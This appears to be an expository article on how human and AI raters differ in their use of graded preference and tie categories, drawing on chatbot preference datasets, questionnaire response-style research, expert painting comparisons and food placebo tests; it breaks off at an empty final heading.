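# How raters differ in their use of graded preference scales

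## What a graded comparison records

A graded comparison is a judgment of two options that records which is better and by how much, usually with a category for ties. Market researchers have used such judgments to compare drinks and cigarette brands. Developers of AI systems now collect them in large numbers to train and evaluate chatbots. A rater, who may be a person or another AI model, reads two answers to the same question and picks a label such as "slightly better" or "much better". Some raters readily choose the strongest label, some stay near the middle, and some almost never report a tie. The same label from two raters may therefore not mean the same strength of preference.

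Suppose three raters compare the same pair of chatbot answers, A and B. One says A is much better, another says A is slightly better, and the third calls it a tie. They may disagree about the answers, or they may all see the same modest advantage for A and use different labels for it. An analyst cannot tell which from the three labels alone, and would need a model of how raters turn a perception into a label. The raters' choices also depend on which labels were available.

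### Common formats

In the simplest format, a rater votes for A, B, or a tie. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three collections of such votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous language models. Ties made up roughly 30–40% of each collection.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes a fourth button that the site has also offered, "both are bad". This option doesn't fit on a scale from A to B, because it compares the answers with a standard of acceptability and not with each other. That standard rose between 2023 and 2024. Among fourteen pairs of unchanged models that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes increased from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all pairs of unchanged models, the stronger model's share of decisive votes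 showed no trend in 2024. An analyst who counts "both are bad" as a tie would therefore mistake a rising standard for a growing similarity between the answers.

A five-point format also records how strongly a rater prefers one response. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like chatbots to use remembered information about them, participants chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same", "B slightly better" and "B much better". Of the 821 judgments that the researchers kept, 148 were ties.

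Two large public datasets from the chipmaker Nvidia use a scale that runs from −3 (the first answer is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to more than 40,000 pairs with over 6,400 raters. The released labels have seven levels, but raters chose among six strength categories with no 0, or declared that neither answer was valid. The HelpSteer2 team left out the tie to discourage noncommittal ratings and make raters look harder at small differences, and told raters to prefer the shorter answer if they found the two otherwise equal.

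The 0 comes from processing the raters' judgments. For each pair, the HelpSteer2 team kept the three most similar judgments, dropped the pair if these still spread over more than two points, and rounded their average. Under these rules, a 0 can arise only when raters report slight preferences in opposite directions, as with −1, −1 and 1. About 22% of the HelpSteer2 pairs received a 0. It records a split among raters rather than a tie in any rater's score, although some raters wrote in their comments that the answers were equal.

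### From perception to label

The usual model assumes a latent difference d, the unobserved gap in value between the two options, which is positive when A is better. In each comparison, the rater perceives x = d + noise, where the noise is random and centred on zero. Thresholds are the values of x at which the rater moves from one category to the next, and the rater reports the category whose thresholds enclose x.

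The five-point format needs four thresholds. If the rater treats A and B alike, the thresholds are symmetric around zero, so two numbers, t and m, describe them all. The rater reports a tie when the perceived difference x is between −t and t, a range called the tie band. The rater reports "A slightly better" when x is between t and m, and "A much better" when x is above m. The corresponding thresholds for B are −t and −m. In a format without a tie, t is zero, and the rater has to pick a side however small x is.

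To turn this into probabilities, the model needs a distribution for the noise. A common choice is the logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal. The probability that x falls below a point c is then σ((c − d)/s), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) and s is the noise scale, which is larger for less consistent raters. Each category's probability is the difference between two such values:

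- P(A much better) = 1 − σ((m − d)/s)
- P(A slightly better) = σ((m − d)/s) − σ((t − d)/s)
- P(tie) = σ((t − d)/s) − σ((−t − d)/s)
- P(B slightly better) = σ((−t − d)/s) − σ((−m − d)/s)
- P(B much better) = σ((−m − d)/s)

*Models for Paired Comparison Data* (Cattelan, 2012) traces the version of this model with a single tie category to Glenn and David in 1960, who used normal noise, and to Rao and Kupper in 1967, who used logistic noise. Without the tie category, the logistic version becomes the Bradley–Terry model, the standard model for ungraded choices.

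Cattelan fits the model to data from students in Vienna who compared universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 61% chose London, 9% had no preference and 30% chose Paris. With normal noise, the fitted model puts London 0.43 above Paris and the edge of the tie band at 0.15. Those values imply shares of 61%, 11% and 28%.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) apply the logistic version to reward models, which score chatbot answers during training. They use one set of thresholds for all raters. They define a 0 to mean that the rater found the answers about equal or the choice unclear, which fits the five-point format better than the HelpSteer data they train on. They also prove that the thresholds must be symmetric if raters report the same strengths when the two answers swap places. Real data nearly meet this condition. In HelpSteer2, raters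 preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%, perhaps because they favoured what they read last or because stronger models wrote more of the second answers.

Rater noise is the random variation in a rater's perception of the same pair from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 73.9% where they had first said "much better" and 58.6% where they had said "slightly better". The model predicts a gap in this direction because a large perceived difference usually reflects a larger d, and noise is then less likely to change the sign of the perceived difference. But the two groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so chance could account for much of the gap.

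### Three raters and one pair

Suppose that in the opening example d = 1, so A is better, and every rater has a noise scale of 1. The raters differ only in their thresholds. A moderate rater has t = 0.4 and m = 1.5. An extreme rater has t = 0.1 and m = 0.6, so they almost always take a side and readily call it "much better". A tie-prone rater has t = 1.0 and m = 2.5.

For the moderate rater the calculation runs as follows:

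- P(A much better) = 1 − σ(0.5) = 1 − 0.622 ≈ 0.38
- P(A slightly better) = σ(0.5) − σ(−0.6) = 0.622 − 0.354 ≈ 0.27
- P(tie) = σ(−0.6) − σ(−1.4) = 0.354 − 0.198 ≈ 0.16
- P(B slightly better) = σ(−1.4) − σ(−2.5) = 0.198 − 0.076 ≈ 0.12
- P(B much better) = σ(−2.5) ≈ 0.08

The same steps give the other two rows of the table. Because of rounding, a row may not add up to exactly 1.

| Rater | t | m | A much better | A slightly better | Tie | B slightly better | B much better |
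|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Extreme | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Tie-prone | 1.0 | 2.5 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.03 |

All three raters perceive the difference equally well, and each sees A ahead with probability σ(1), or 0.73. But the extreme rater reports "A much better" more than three times as often as the tie-prone rater, and reports a tie about a tenth as often. The raters can give the three labels in the opening example even when they perceive the same difference. If all three perceive a difference of 0.8, the extreme rater reports "much better", the moderate rater "slightly better" and the tie-prone rater a tie.

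The extreme rater also makes stronger errors, calling the worse answer "much better" 17% of the time, against 3% for the tie-prone rater. The tie-prone rater can look more perceptive than the others. When ties are excluded, 81% of this rater's labels favour A, compared with 74% of the extreme rater's, but only because the tie-prone rater records as ties many close calls that noise would have turned into errors.

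A rater's habits show most clearly when the two answers are equal (d = 0). Cattelan, drawing on work by Böckenholt and Dillon, uses the probability of each category in this case to measure a rater's bias towards it. The extreme rater reports a tie 5% of the time and calls one of the answers much better 71% of the time. The figures for the tie-prone rater are 46% and 15%.

### Response styles

Psychologists who study questionnaires use the term response style for a tendency to favour certain categories whatever the rater is judging. Raters with an extreme response style tend to choose the end categories, and those with a midpoint response style tend to choose the middle category or those near it. A rater with a strong response style may be paying close attention. In *Response biases*, Wetzel, Böhnke and Brown distinguish both styles from careless responding, in which an inattentive person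 answers seemingly at random or repeats a sequence of answers regardless of the question.

Meiser, Ulitzsch and Henninger (2026), in *Accounting for response styles in rating data using IRT and IRTree models*, show how each style corresponds to a shift in thresholds. Under extreme response style, the outermost thresholds move inward, so the end categories cover more of the scale. Under midpoint response style, the thresholds around the middle categories move outward. (Their model defines a threshold slightly differently, as the point where two neighbouring categories are equally likely, but the shifts are in the same direction.) The extreme and tie-prone raters in the table are simple cases of the two styles. However, t and m need not move together. A rater with a small t and a large m would rarely report a tie or say "much better", and would label nearly every pair "slightly better".

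Two raters can therefore use the same label for different perceived differences, or different labels for the same perceived difference. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) illustrates this for questionnaires with three imaginary countries. Two of the countries have the same average answer on a nine-point scale although their people feel differently, and another pair have different average answers although their people feel the same.

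A tie also doesn't show that two models are equally good, because d describes the pair of answers and not the models that wrote them. Tang and colleagues found almost no relation between how close two models were in the rankings and how often voters declared a tie. Ties were about 37% more likely on very easy questions and 35% more likely on highly objective ones, where a weak model and a strong one can both give the right answer.

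### Why record strength at all

A bare choice between A and B would avoid most of these difficulties, but it would also leave out how far apart the options are. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, imagine a model that corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt and a rival that offers slightly better style on two others. The rival wins two to one if only bare choices are counted. They prove that no training method that uses only such choices can always find the model people would prefer overall.

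The Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how often people choose A, but choice rates can look alike even when strengths differ. Nearly everyone would choose an answer without a spelling mistake over one with it, just as nearly everyone would choose an answer without harmful medical advice. Most datasets also contain only one judgment per pair, so there is no rate to calculate. Strength labels help only partly, because they put differences in order but don't establish how many "slightly betters" equal one "much better". Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked their raters how much they would pay for the better answer instead.

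Preference strength also supports conclusions about pairs that nobody compared. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, point out that if A is strongly preferred to C but only weakly to B, then B is probably better than C. Strength also matters for risky decisions, because whether to gamble on a good outcome depends on how much better it is than the safe alternative.

Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) prove in *When Less Is More* that if the goal is only to rank the options, reducing graded judgments to bare choices can recover the ranking more accurately under a simple counting method. Their result rests on the strong assumption that a rater's votes for A are equally likely to be strong however much better A is, so the strength label adds noise and no information about the gap. In the threshold model the label does add information. When the moderate rater favours A, the label is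 "much better" 45% of the time at d = 0, 58% at d = 1 and 88% at d = 3.

Xu and colleagues also give an example of the information lost when only bare choices are recorded. One person strongly prefers the first item and another slightly prefers the second. Their bare choices cancel out, while their graded labels favour the first item. This assumes that both people use the labels in the same way. If the first person is the extreme rater and perceived a difference of 0.7, and the second is the moderate rater and perceived −1.4, they would give these same labels, but their average perception would favour the second item.

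## What questionnaire research has found about rating habits

In the last example, two raters' habits reversed the conclusion about which item people preferred. Most research on such habits uses questionnaires in which people mark how strongly they agree or disagree with a statement, usually on a scale of four to seven points. Respondents judge one statement rather than compare two options, but their answers can still reflect habit as well as opinion.

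### Counting a style

The simplest measure of extreme response style is the share of a person's answers that fall in the end categories. The share in the middle category similarly measures midpoint response style. Greenleaf (1992), in *Measuring Extreme Response Style*, proposed that the extreme response measure is more accurate if the items are uncorrelated and each draws the same share of extreme answers.

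If a researcher counted end answers over ten statements about religion, a devout believer and a committed atheist would both score high because both have strong views on religion. Few people have strong views on sixty unrelated topics, so someone who prefers the ends across all of them is more likely to be answering out of habit. It also helps if each item has an equal share of end answers, because an item that nearly everyone answers at the ends does little to distinguish people.

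Zhang and Wang (2020), in *Validity of Three IRT Models*, used counts of this kind for 7,570 university students in Germany. The sixty items had seven points each and were almost unrelated, with an average absolute correlation of 0.06. On average, students gave end answers to 29% of the items and midpoint answers to 16%. The share of end answers had a standard deviation of 13 percentage points, so students within one standard deviation of the average gave end answers to between 16% and 42% of the items. If all the students had the same tendency, chance would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points over sixty items, so most of the spread reflects real differences between students.

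Raw counts of end answers are hard to compare across scales of different lengths. A person who used every category equally often would give 50% end answers on a four-point scale and 29% on a seven-point scale. In a second dataset that Zhang and Wang analysed, 1,725 students in Shanghai gave end answers 39% of the time on 30 items with four-point scales. This is higher than the German figure, but does not by itself show that the Shanghai students had a stronger tendency to choose the ends.

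When the items share a topic, the number of end-of-scale answers can reflect how people respond to the items' content rather than their rating style. In *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests*, people with higher emotional intelligence gave more of these answers because they recognised that some items were clearly right or clearly wrong.

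Statistical models meant to separate rating habits from real opinions can still confuse them. Zhang and Wang estimated extreme response style, the habit of choosing end answers, among students in Shanghai from eight statements about confidence in mathematics. In one model, the estimates correlated at 0.51 with the students' mathematics scores but at only 0.37 with the number of end answers they gave on thirty other items. That number was almost unrelated to the scores (0.04), so the estimates seem to have reflected a good deal of justified confidence. When Zhang and Wang added five statements about anxiety over mathematics, the correlation with scores fell to 0.40 and the correlation with end answers rose to 0.47. One reason they suggest is that a student is unlikely to be both very confident and very anxious, so end answers to both sets of statements are better evidence of a habit.

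Researchers have looked for response styles in questions of fact as well as opinion. In *Response styles in factual items*, He and van de Vijver (2016) calculated extreme and midpoint indexes from the factual answers of 152,514 people in 22 countries. Content still influences answers to factual questions, however, because the true answer may lie at an end of the scale.

### How common the differences are

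A much broader test uses data from PISA, the Programme for International Student Assessment, which gives questionnaires to 15-year-olds in dozens of countries. Schoenmakers, Tijmstra and colleagues (2026), in *How Extreme Is It Anyways?*, collected four-point attitude scales from the rounds between 2000 and 2022, on subjects such as enjoyment of reading. They treated each scale in each country and year as a separate dataset. They dropped datasets with fewer than 1,000 students, with almost uniform agreement or disagreement, or with signs that the scale measured more than one attitude. This left 1,457 of the original 2,960 datasets.

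The researchers fitted seven models to each dataset. One explained the answers by the students' attitudes alone, and the other six added a factor for each student's tendency to use the end categories. An extra factor gives a model more freedom to fit the data, so they compared the models on four standard criteria that reward fit and penalise complexity. The attitude-only model did not come first in any dataset when they compared all seven. It came first in three datasets when they compared it with only the two most complex models, probably because the criteria penalise those two heavily.

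Schoenmakers and colleagues describe this as an extremely high prevalence of extreme response style. "Prevalence" here means that the students in a dataset differed in how readily they chose the end categories, beyond what their attitudes could explain. It doesn't mean that most students are extreme raters. The models can only detect differences between students, because there is no neutral rate of choosing the end categories to compare each student with. If everyone in a dataset used "strongly agree" equally freely, the models would detect no extreme response style, however often the label appeared.

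The differences were also large enough to affect individual answers. In about 80% of the datasets, the best model treated an answer as two steps: the student first agrees or disagrees, and then decides whether to use the end category. On average, style in these models had about as much influence on the second step as the attitude the scale was meant to measure.

The respondents were teenagers who had little at stake and may have been tired by the long questionnaire. All the scales had four points, so there was no midpoint to study. A style model might also fit the data better for reasons unrelated to style, for example because a scale measures a second attitude that the simpler model leaves out. That possibility weakens the claim about every dataset more than the general finding, because a second attitude can't easily explain why some of the German students preferred the ends of the scale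 across sixty unrelated items.

### Countries, age and education

Many researchers have studied differences between countries, partly because these could distort international comparisons. Chen, Lee and Stevenson (1995), in *Response Style and Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Rating Scales*, analysed the answers of 5,162 high school students to 57 seven-point items. The students came from Sendai in Japan (944), Taipei in Taiwan (1,357), Edmonton and Calgary in Canada (687), and two areas of the United States (2,174). The Japanese and Taiwanese students used the midpoint more than the North Americans did, and the US students used the ends more than the other three groups did.

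The differences were small and generally did not change how the countries compared on average answers. The imaginary countries in the previous section, whose average answers misrepresented their people's feelings, therefore show an error that is possible but not typical. Chen, Lee and Stevenson also found that, within each of the four groups, students who endorsed individualism more strongly used the ends of the scale more and the midpoint less. Nationality is therefore only a rough guide to how a particular person will use a scale, and adjusting for it alone would probably leave most of the variation between raters.

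Greenleaf found that extreme responding among US adults on a consumer panel was related to age, education and household income, but not to gender. Batchelor and Miao (2016) combined the results of 174 articles in *Extreme Response Style*. They also report links with age and education, as well as with gender, race and intelligence. The relationship with age was not linear, so a single correlation would describe it poorly.

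The meta-analysis also connects extreme responding to features of the questionnaire, namely the number of points on the scale and the number of items. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra (2025), in *Distinguishing Between Models for Extreme and Midpoint Response Styles as Opposite Poles*, cite evidence that extreme responding also changes with the visual distance between the options and with whether they are arranged horizontally or vertically. Similar groups of raters could therefore appear to have different habits if they used different forms.

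### Whether a style lasts

If a rater's style is stable, a researcher can measure it once and use the result later. Greenleaf found that extreme responding was stable over a long survey. He also compared surveys from 1975 and 1987 and found that the distribution of the style in the population had hardly changed. This comparison doesn't show that individuals kept their habits over those twelve years, because individual changes could have cancelled out.

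Studies that follow the same people over time give more direct evidence of whether rating habits last. In *The Stability of Individual Response Styles*, Weijters, Geuens and Schillewaert gave people two questionnaires a year apart, with a different random set of items each time. They concluded that response styles, including extreme and midpoint responding, have an important stable component.

*The Stability of Extreme Response Style and Acquiescence Over 8 Years* (Wetzel, Ludtke and colleagues, 2016) used a German panel study to examine extreme responding and acquiescence, the tendency to agree regardless of the statement. The researchers drew random sets of items from a large pool and divided the differences between people at any one time into a lasting part and a part specific to the occasion. On average, the lasting part made up 49% to 59% of these differences, depending on the set of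 items. This corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.5 to 0.6 between people's response styles at two widely separated times, once measurement error is removed. That is high over several years, but it still allows considerable change.

Ames (2021), in *Measuring Response Style Stability Across Constructs With Item Response Trees*, reached a less favourable conclusion about the stability of response styles, even within a single sitting. Online, 1,199 people completed three questionnaires in the same order: eleven five-point items on medicinal cannabis, ten five-point items on climate change, and thirteen four-point items on social media. A model that estimated each person's extreme and midpoint styles separately for each questionnaire fitted much better than one that gave each person a single extreme style and a single midpoint style throughout.

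People's response styles were positively but weakly correlated across topics. Midpoint responding on cannabis and on climate change correlated at 0.33, and extreme responding on cannabis and on social media at 0.21. Extreme responding correlated more strongly between the two five-point questionnaires than between questionnaires with different formats. Answers at the ends of the scale made up 46% of the total for cannabis, 25% for climate change and 8% for social media. Since topic and format changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

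The model may explain some of the instability. It treats an answer as a series of choices (whether to take a side, which side, and whether to go to the end of the scale), and it assumes that the last choice depends only on style. A person who feels strongly about medicinal cannabis and marks "strongly agree" throughout will therefore look like an extreme rater on that questionnaire, but with the same habits may look moderate on one about social media, where their opinions are milder. Zhang and Wang point out this weakness in models of the same kind. Their estimates from Shanghai, which tracked mathematics scores more closely than the count of end answers, suggest that it matters in practice. Most of the best-fitting PISA models avoid the problem because attitude also affects the last choice in them.

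The two sets of findings can also be reconciled, because the long-term studies used items drawn at random from many topics, while Ames measured each topic separately. If extreme responding on any two topics correlated at 0.3, averages over two different sets of ten topics would correlate at about 0.8, because averaging would largely cancel out what is peculiar to each topic. A person can therefore have a lasting general habit that predicts their behaviour on any one topic rather poorly. Someone correcting a rater's labels on one kind of material would do better to measure the rater's habits on that material than to use a score from an unrelated questionnaire.

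### One dimension or two

Researchers also disagree about whether extreme and midpoint responding are opposites or separate habits. If they are opposites, one number can describe where a person stands between them. Separate habits would require two numbers, because a person could give many answers at the ends and in the middle but few in between. In a graded comparison, such a rater would have a wide tie band and a second threshold just beyond it, so they would report nearly every difference as "much better".

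Some of the disagreement about whether response styles are mutually exclusive comes from how the styles are defined. *Modified Logistic Regression Approaches to Eliminating the Impact of Response Styles* treats extreme and "mild" responding as mutually exclusive because nobody can show both on the same item. But it defines mild responding as choosing any category between the two ends, so the two styles are opposites by definition. The question is open only when the second style means a preference for the midpoint itself, and even then it concerns a person's pattern over many items, not one answer.

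Among the German students, the shares of end and midpoint answers correlated at −0.40, but this does not by itself show a single dimension, because two unrelated habits could produce the same correlation. An answer at one of the ends can't also be at the midpoint, so people who use the ends more have fewer answers left for the middle. If the way students divided their remaining answers between the midpoint and the other categories were unrelated to how often they used the ends, the averages and standard deviations that Zhang and Wang report would still imply a correlation of about −0.4.

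A better test is to fit both versions to the same answers. In the one-dimensional version, a habit that makes the ends more likely also makes the midpoint less likely. The other version gives each style its own factor. Schoenmakers, Bolsinova and Tijmstra first checked whether researchers could tell which version was correct. They simulated answers from 250 to 1,000 people to ten or twenty five-point items, and chose between the models using AIC and BIC, two common criteria that penalise complexity. BIC penalises it more heavily.

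When the simulated people had one style dimension, each criterion identified it at least 99% of the time. When they had two, AIC identified both in 92–94% of cases, but BIC did so in only 64–69%. In some conditions with weak styles, few people and few items, BIC never detected the second dimension. A small study that uses BIC and reports a single dimension may therefore have missed a second one.

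The same researchers then analysed real answers from 28,925 students in Spain, who had completed ten items on assertiveness and ten on curiosity for PISA 2022. With a sample this large, both criteria clearly favoured treating use of the ends and use of the midpoint as two dimensions rather than as opposites. The two styles correlated at −0.23, so students who used the ends more had only a slight tendency to use the midpoint less. The researchers chose Spain because it had the most students and did not claim that the result would hold elsewhere.

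### Careless answers that look like a style

Careless answering can also produce patterns that resemble a rating style. The clearest case is straight-lining, or giving the same answer to every item without reading it. Someone who marks "strongly agree" every time looks like an extreme rater, and someone who always marks the midpoint looks like a midpoint rater. Items with reversed wording can expose some, but not all, straight-lining, since an attentive person should not strongly agree with both a statement and its opposite.

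Alarcon and Lee (2022), in *The Relationship of Insufficient Effort Responding and Response Styles*, compared carelessness and response style among 743 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They accepted everyone who applied so that the sample would contain enough careless people to study. The questionnaire included eleven checks for carelessness, which were either absurd statements, such as "I can teleport across time and space", or items that told people which answer to select. Alarcon and Lee classed people as careless if they failed at least five checks or averaged under two seconds per item on more than half the pages. They removed 336 people on this basis, 45% of the sample.

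They also calculated two indexes from the answers themselves, one for seemingly random answering and one for long runs of identical answers. Before the removals, the random-answering index correlated with extreme responding on four of the five questionnaires (0.27 to 0.49), while the identical-answers index did so on only two (0.12 and 0.26).

On those four questionnaires, the correlations between the random index and extreme style were slightly higher after careless people were removed, at 0.29 to 0.55. They should have fallen if careless people had created the link. The random index may instead be detecting extreme style, because it relies on unusual combinations of answers, which an attentive person who favours the ends of the scale can also produce. Alarcon and Lee warn that one of its components can flag people who answered honestly, so they did not use either index to decide whom to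 remove.

A questionnaire about negative feelings shows how carelessness can be mistaken for midpoint responding. On a scale from 1 ("very slightly or not at all") to 5 ("extremely"), the average answer was 2.44 in the full sample and 1.74 among those who passed the checks for carelessness. People who failed more checks used the midpoint more (a correlation of 0.52) and the ends less (−0.51). The likely explanation is that most attentive people had few negative feelings to report and chose the bottom category, while careless people spread their answers over the scale. Counting end and middle answers would therefore have classed many attentive people as extreme raters and many careless people as midpoint raters.

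Careless raters stand out more or less depending on the questionnaire's format and topic. Someone who clicked at random on the German students' seven-point items would give about 29% end answers and 14% midpoint answers, almost exactly like the average student. On the social media questionnaire that Ames used, the same person would give about 50% end answers, compared with an average of 8%. Researchers therefore can't rely on unusual styles to find careless raters, and need separate evidence such as response times or items with a known correct answer.

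## How much raters differ when they compare two options

People who fill in a questionnaire have to decide how strong an opinion must be to count as "strongly agree". Raters who only pick the better of two options make no such decision, but those who also grade their preference must decide how large a difference counts as a preference at all and how large a difference counts as "much better". Raters' habits should therefore affect their use of the tie and strength categories more than their choice of side. Most of the evidence fits this, although some raters also seem to favour an option because of its position.

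### Adding grades to a plain choice

Some personality questionnaires ask people which of two statements describes them better. Brown and Maydeu-Olivares (2018), in *Ordinal Factor Analysis of Graded-Preference Questionnaire Data*, explain that people who rate statements one at a time can agree with all of them, which is impossible when they have to choose. But they propose adding grades such as "slightly more" and "much more" to the choice, because test takers complain about having to choose when both statements fit them equally well, and a bare choice gives researchers less information than two ratings. Lingel, Bürkner and colleagues simulated 960 conditions in *Measuring Personality When Stakes Are High* and found that more response categories generally made scores more reliable.

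Zhang, Luo and Li (2024), in *Moving beyond Likert and Traditional Forced-Choice Scales*, tested whether the grades bring back response styles. Using two samples of more than 4,000 people, they compared forced-choice questions with two, four and five response options to rating scales with the same numbers. In the five-option version, people could say that one statement was much more or slightly more like them, or that both were equally like them. The four-option version left out the "equally" option.

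The comparisons were less prone to response styles than the matching rating scales, but people who could grade their choices still showed some. Extreme response style was moderate in the four-option version and weak in the five-option version, which added a middle category and also showed a weak midpoint response style. The researchers recommend the five-option version where extreme responding is a concern.

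Bo Zhang, the lead author, said in a University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announcement that a plain choice gives people no way to show response biases. It does prevent differences in how people use a scale, but they can still favour whichever option they see first. The study's participants were describing themselves, so raters who compare chatbot answers or pictures may have stronger or weaker habits.

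### Fifteen experts, two formats

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for individual raters. Its dataset, PPAINT, contains 150 Chinese paintings, with 50 each of flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Five specialists from fine-arts academies judged each category on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on every criterion. After a two-day break, they compared 612 pairs of the same paintings on the same criteria, choosing A, B or a tie. Each specialist gave 250 scores and made 3,060 comparisons.

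The experts used the rating scale differently, even though they had all seen reference paintings for the score levels. Their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, and their average score from 2.30 to 3.65. When they compared paintings, their tie rates ranged from 0% to 25.7%. Each expert made enough judgments that chance can explain very little of this variation.

The paintings may explain some of this variation. Each category had its own panel, so the experts with the highest and lowest rates may have judged different works. The researchers chose good, medium and poor paintings in every category, so it is unlikely that one panel saw mostly outstanding and terrible works while another saw mostly average ones. But one category could still have contained more closely matched pairs, which would have produced more ties.

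Zhao and colleagues conclude that the experts varied less when comparing than when rating. The two ranges are hard to compare, though, because the comparisons had no strength categories. An expert who favoured the ends of the rating scale could not choose "much better", so the comparisons could show only a habit of reporting or avoiding ties. The difference in tie rates also needn't reflect a large difference in the experts' thresholds for calling a tie. If an expert's perceived differences follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the expert would reach a tie rate of 25.7% by calling a tie only when the difference was within about a third of a standard deviation of zero.

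Experts who reported more ties tended to agree less with the rest of their panel. Zhao and colleagues suggest that excessive ties obscure real differences in quality. These experts may also have found the differences harder to see. Asking them to report fewer ties would recover some information if they saw differences but recorded ties, and would only produce guesses if they were unsure.

Experts also differed in how often they chose painting A, from 52.8% to 70.0% of comparisons. This doesn't necessarily show a habit of preferring one position, because the paintings labelled A may have been better on average, and an expert who reports many ties has fewer comparisons left in which to choose A.

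To compare the two formats, the researchers converted each expert's scores into comparisons, treating equal scores as ties. All five experts then agreed on 28.7% of pairs, against 42.4% when they compared the paintings directly. The conversion probably accounts for part of this gap. If 81% of an expert's scores are 1 or 5, at least a third of randomly chosen pairs will be tied, a larger share than any of the fifteen reported when comparing directly.

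### Disagreement over ties

Two raters can agree that two options are close and still disagree about whether to call them a tie. This kind of disagreement is common in data on chatbots. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers on a five-point scale. In 2,885 of these pairs, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The crowdworkers' label differed from the experts' in 23.6% of those 2,885 pairs. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2%. In the other 14.4%, about three-fifths of the disagreements, one group chose a winner and the other chose a tie.

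Jha found a similar pattern in 246 sets of judgments from another dataset, MT-Bench, which compare the labels its creators chose with those chosen by experts they recruited. The two groups chose different labels in 30.5% of cases and opposite winners in 8.5%, so about seven in ten disagreements involved one group calling a tie.

*Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing* (2021) measured the same problem with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Kappa was 0.25 when the researchers counted every tie as a vote for A and 0.27 when they counted every tie as a vote for B. It fell to 0.07 when they merged A and B, leaving only the distinction between a tie and a preference. They concluded that raters have different thresholds for reporting a preference.

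The low figure doesn't by itself establish that thresholds differ, because noise could produce it even if everyone had the same thresholds. Suppose all the raters are copies of the moderate rater from the first section, and the latent difference is equally likely to be any whole number from −3 to 3. Kappa would be 0.46 with ties merged into one side, but only 0.04 for whether a pair is a tie or a preference. The tie band is narrow compared with the noise, so even one rater who judged the same pair twice would often report a tie once and a preference the other time. PPAINT offers better evidence that thresholds differ, because one expert reported no ties in 3,060 comparisons while another reported nearly 800, and noise alone is very unlikely to explain that gap.

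### Tests with identical samples

Food researchers can make the underlying difference between two options close to zero by serving people the same product twice. Any preference people then report is false, unless it reflects a small difference between, say, one potato chip and another. Jeon, Kim and colleagues did this with more than 2,000 consumers in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (2003). Only about 30% of the Americans who tasted identical chips chose "no preference", whether that option came first, second or third on the response sheet. Korean consumers chose it less often.

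When the form offered two or three "no preference" options instead of one, the share choosing any of them rose to as much as about 60%. In the logistic threshold model, if everyone has the same thresholds and noise, a tie rate of 30% at d = 0 puts the edge of the tie band at 0.62 times the noise scale. A rate of 60% puts it at 1.39 times, so the extra options more than doubled the band's apparent width.

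These group rates don't show how much individuals differ. A rate of 30% could mean that each person reports a tie on three occasions in ten, or that three people in ten always do. *Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) used an identical pair to find consumers who avoid "no preference" so that analysts could remove them, which greatly reduced the sample. But a single pair is weak evidence of a habit. The tie-prone rater from the first section would pick a side on 54% of identical pairs through noise alone, so an analyst could easily remove people who have no objection to ties.

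Researchers can also infer a tie when someone rates two options separately and gives them the same score. Jeon and colleagues found that this produced more "no preference" results than asking directly, among both Americans and Koreans. *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs* compared the direct question with a nine-point liking scale and a six-point scale that combined liking with willingness to buy. The six-point scale gave the fewest false preferences, which the researchers attribute to its having fewer categories, since this makes two ratings more likely to match. The converted scores in PPAINT have the same problem, because the number of inferred ties depends on how a person uses the rating scale as well as on what they prefer.

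### Judging the same pair twice

Repeated judgments hold the material constant, so they show how much of a rater's behaviour is noise. In the three-day repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again 15 percentage points more often after "much better" than after "slightly better" (95% confidence interval from about −7 to 37). A study would need roughly 150 repeats in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size. This estimate is optimistic because it treats the judgments as independent, but ten people supplied all 75 judgments in this test.

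The test also counts a change from "slightly better" to a tie as a failure to choose the same side, so a rater with a wide tie band could look inconsistent after only a small change in perception. The researchers used a language model to select pairs of chatbot answers with substantial differences, so people might be less consistent on ordinary pairs.

The PPAINT experts judged 30 pairs twice, with at least ten other pairs in between, and gave the same answer 78.3% to 93.3% of the time. They were specialists and had much less time to forget their first answers, which could explain why they were more consistent than the raters in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Neither test measured whether raters who tend to choose "much better" keep doing so, because *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* ignored changes in strength of preference and PPAINT did not record it.

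### What public datasets can reveal

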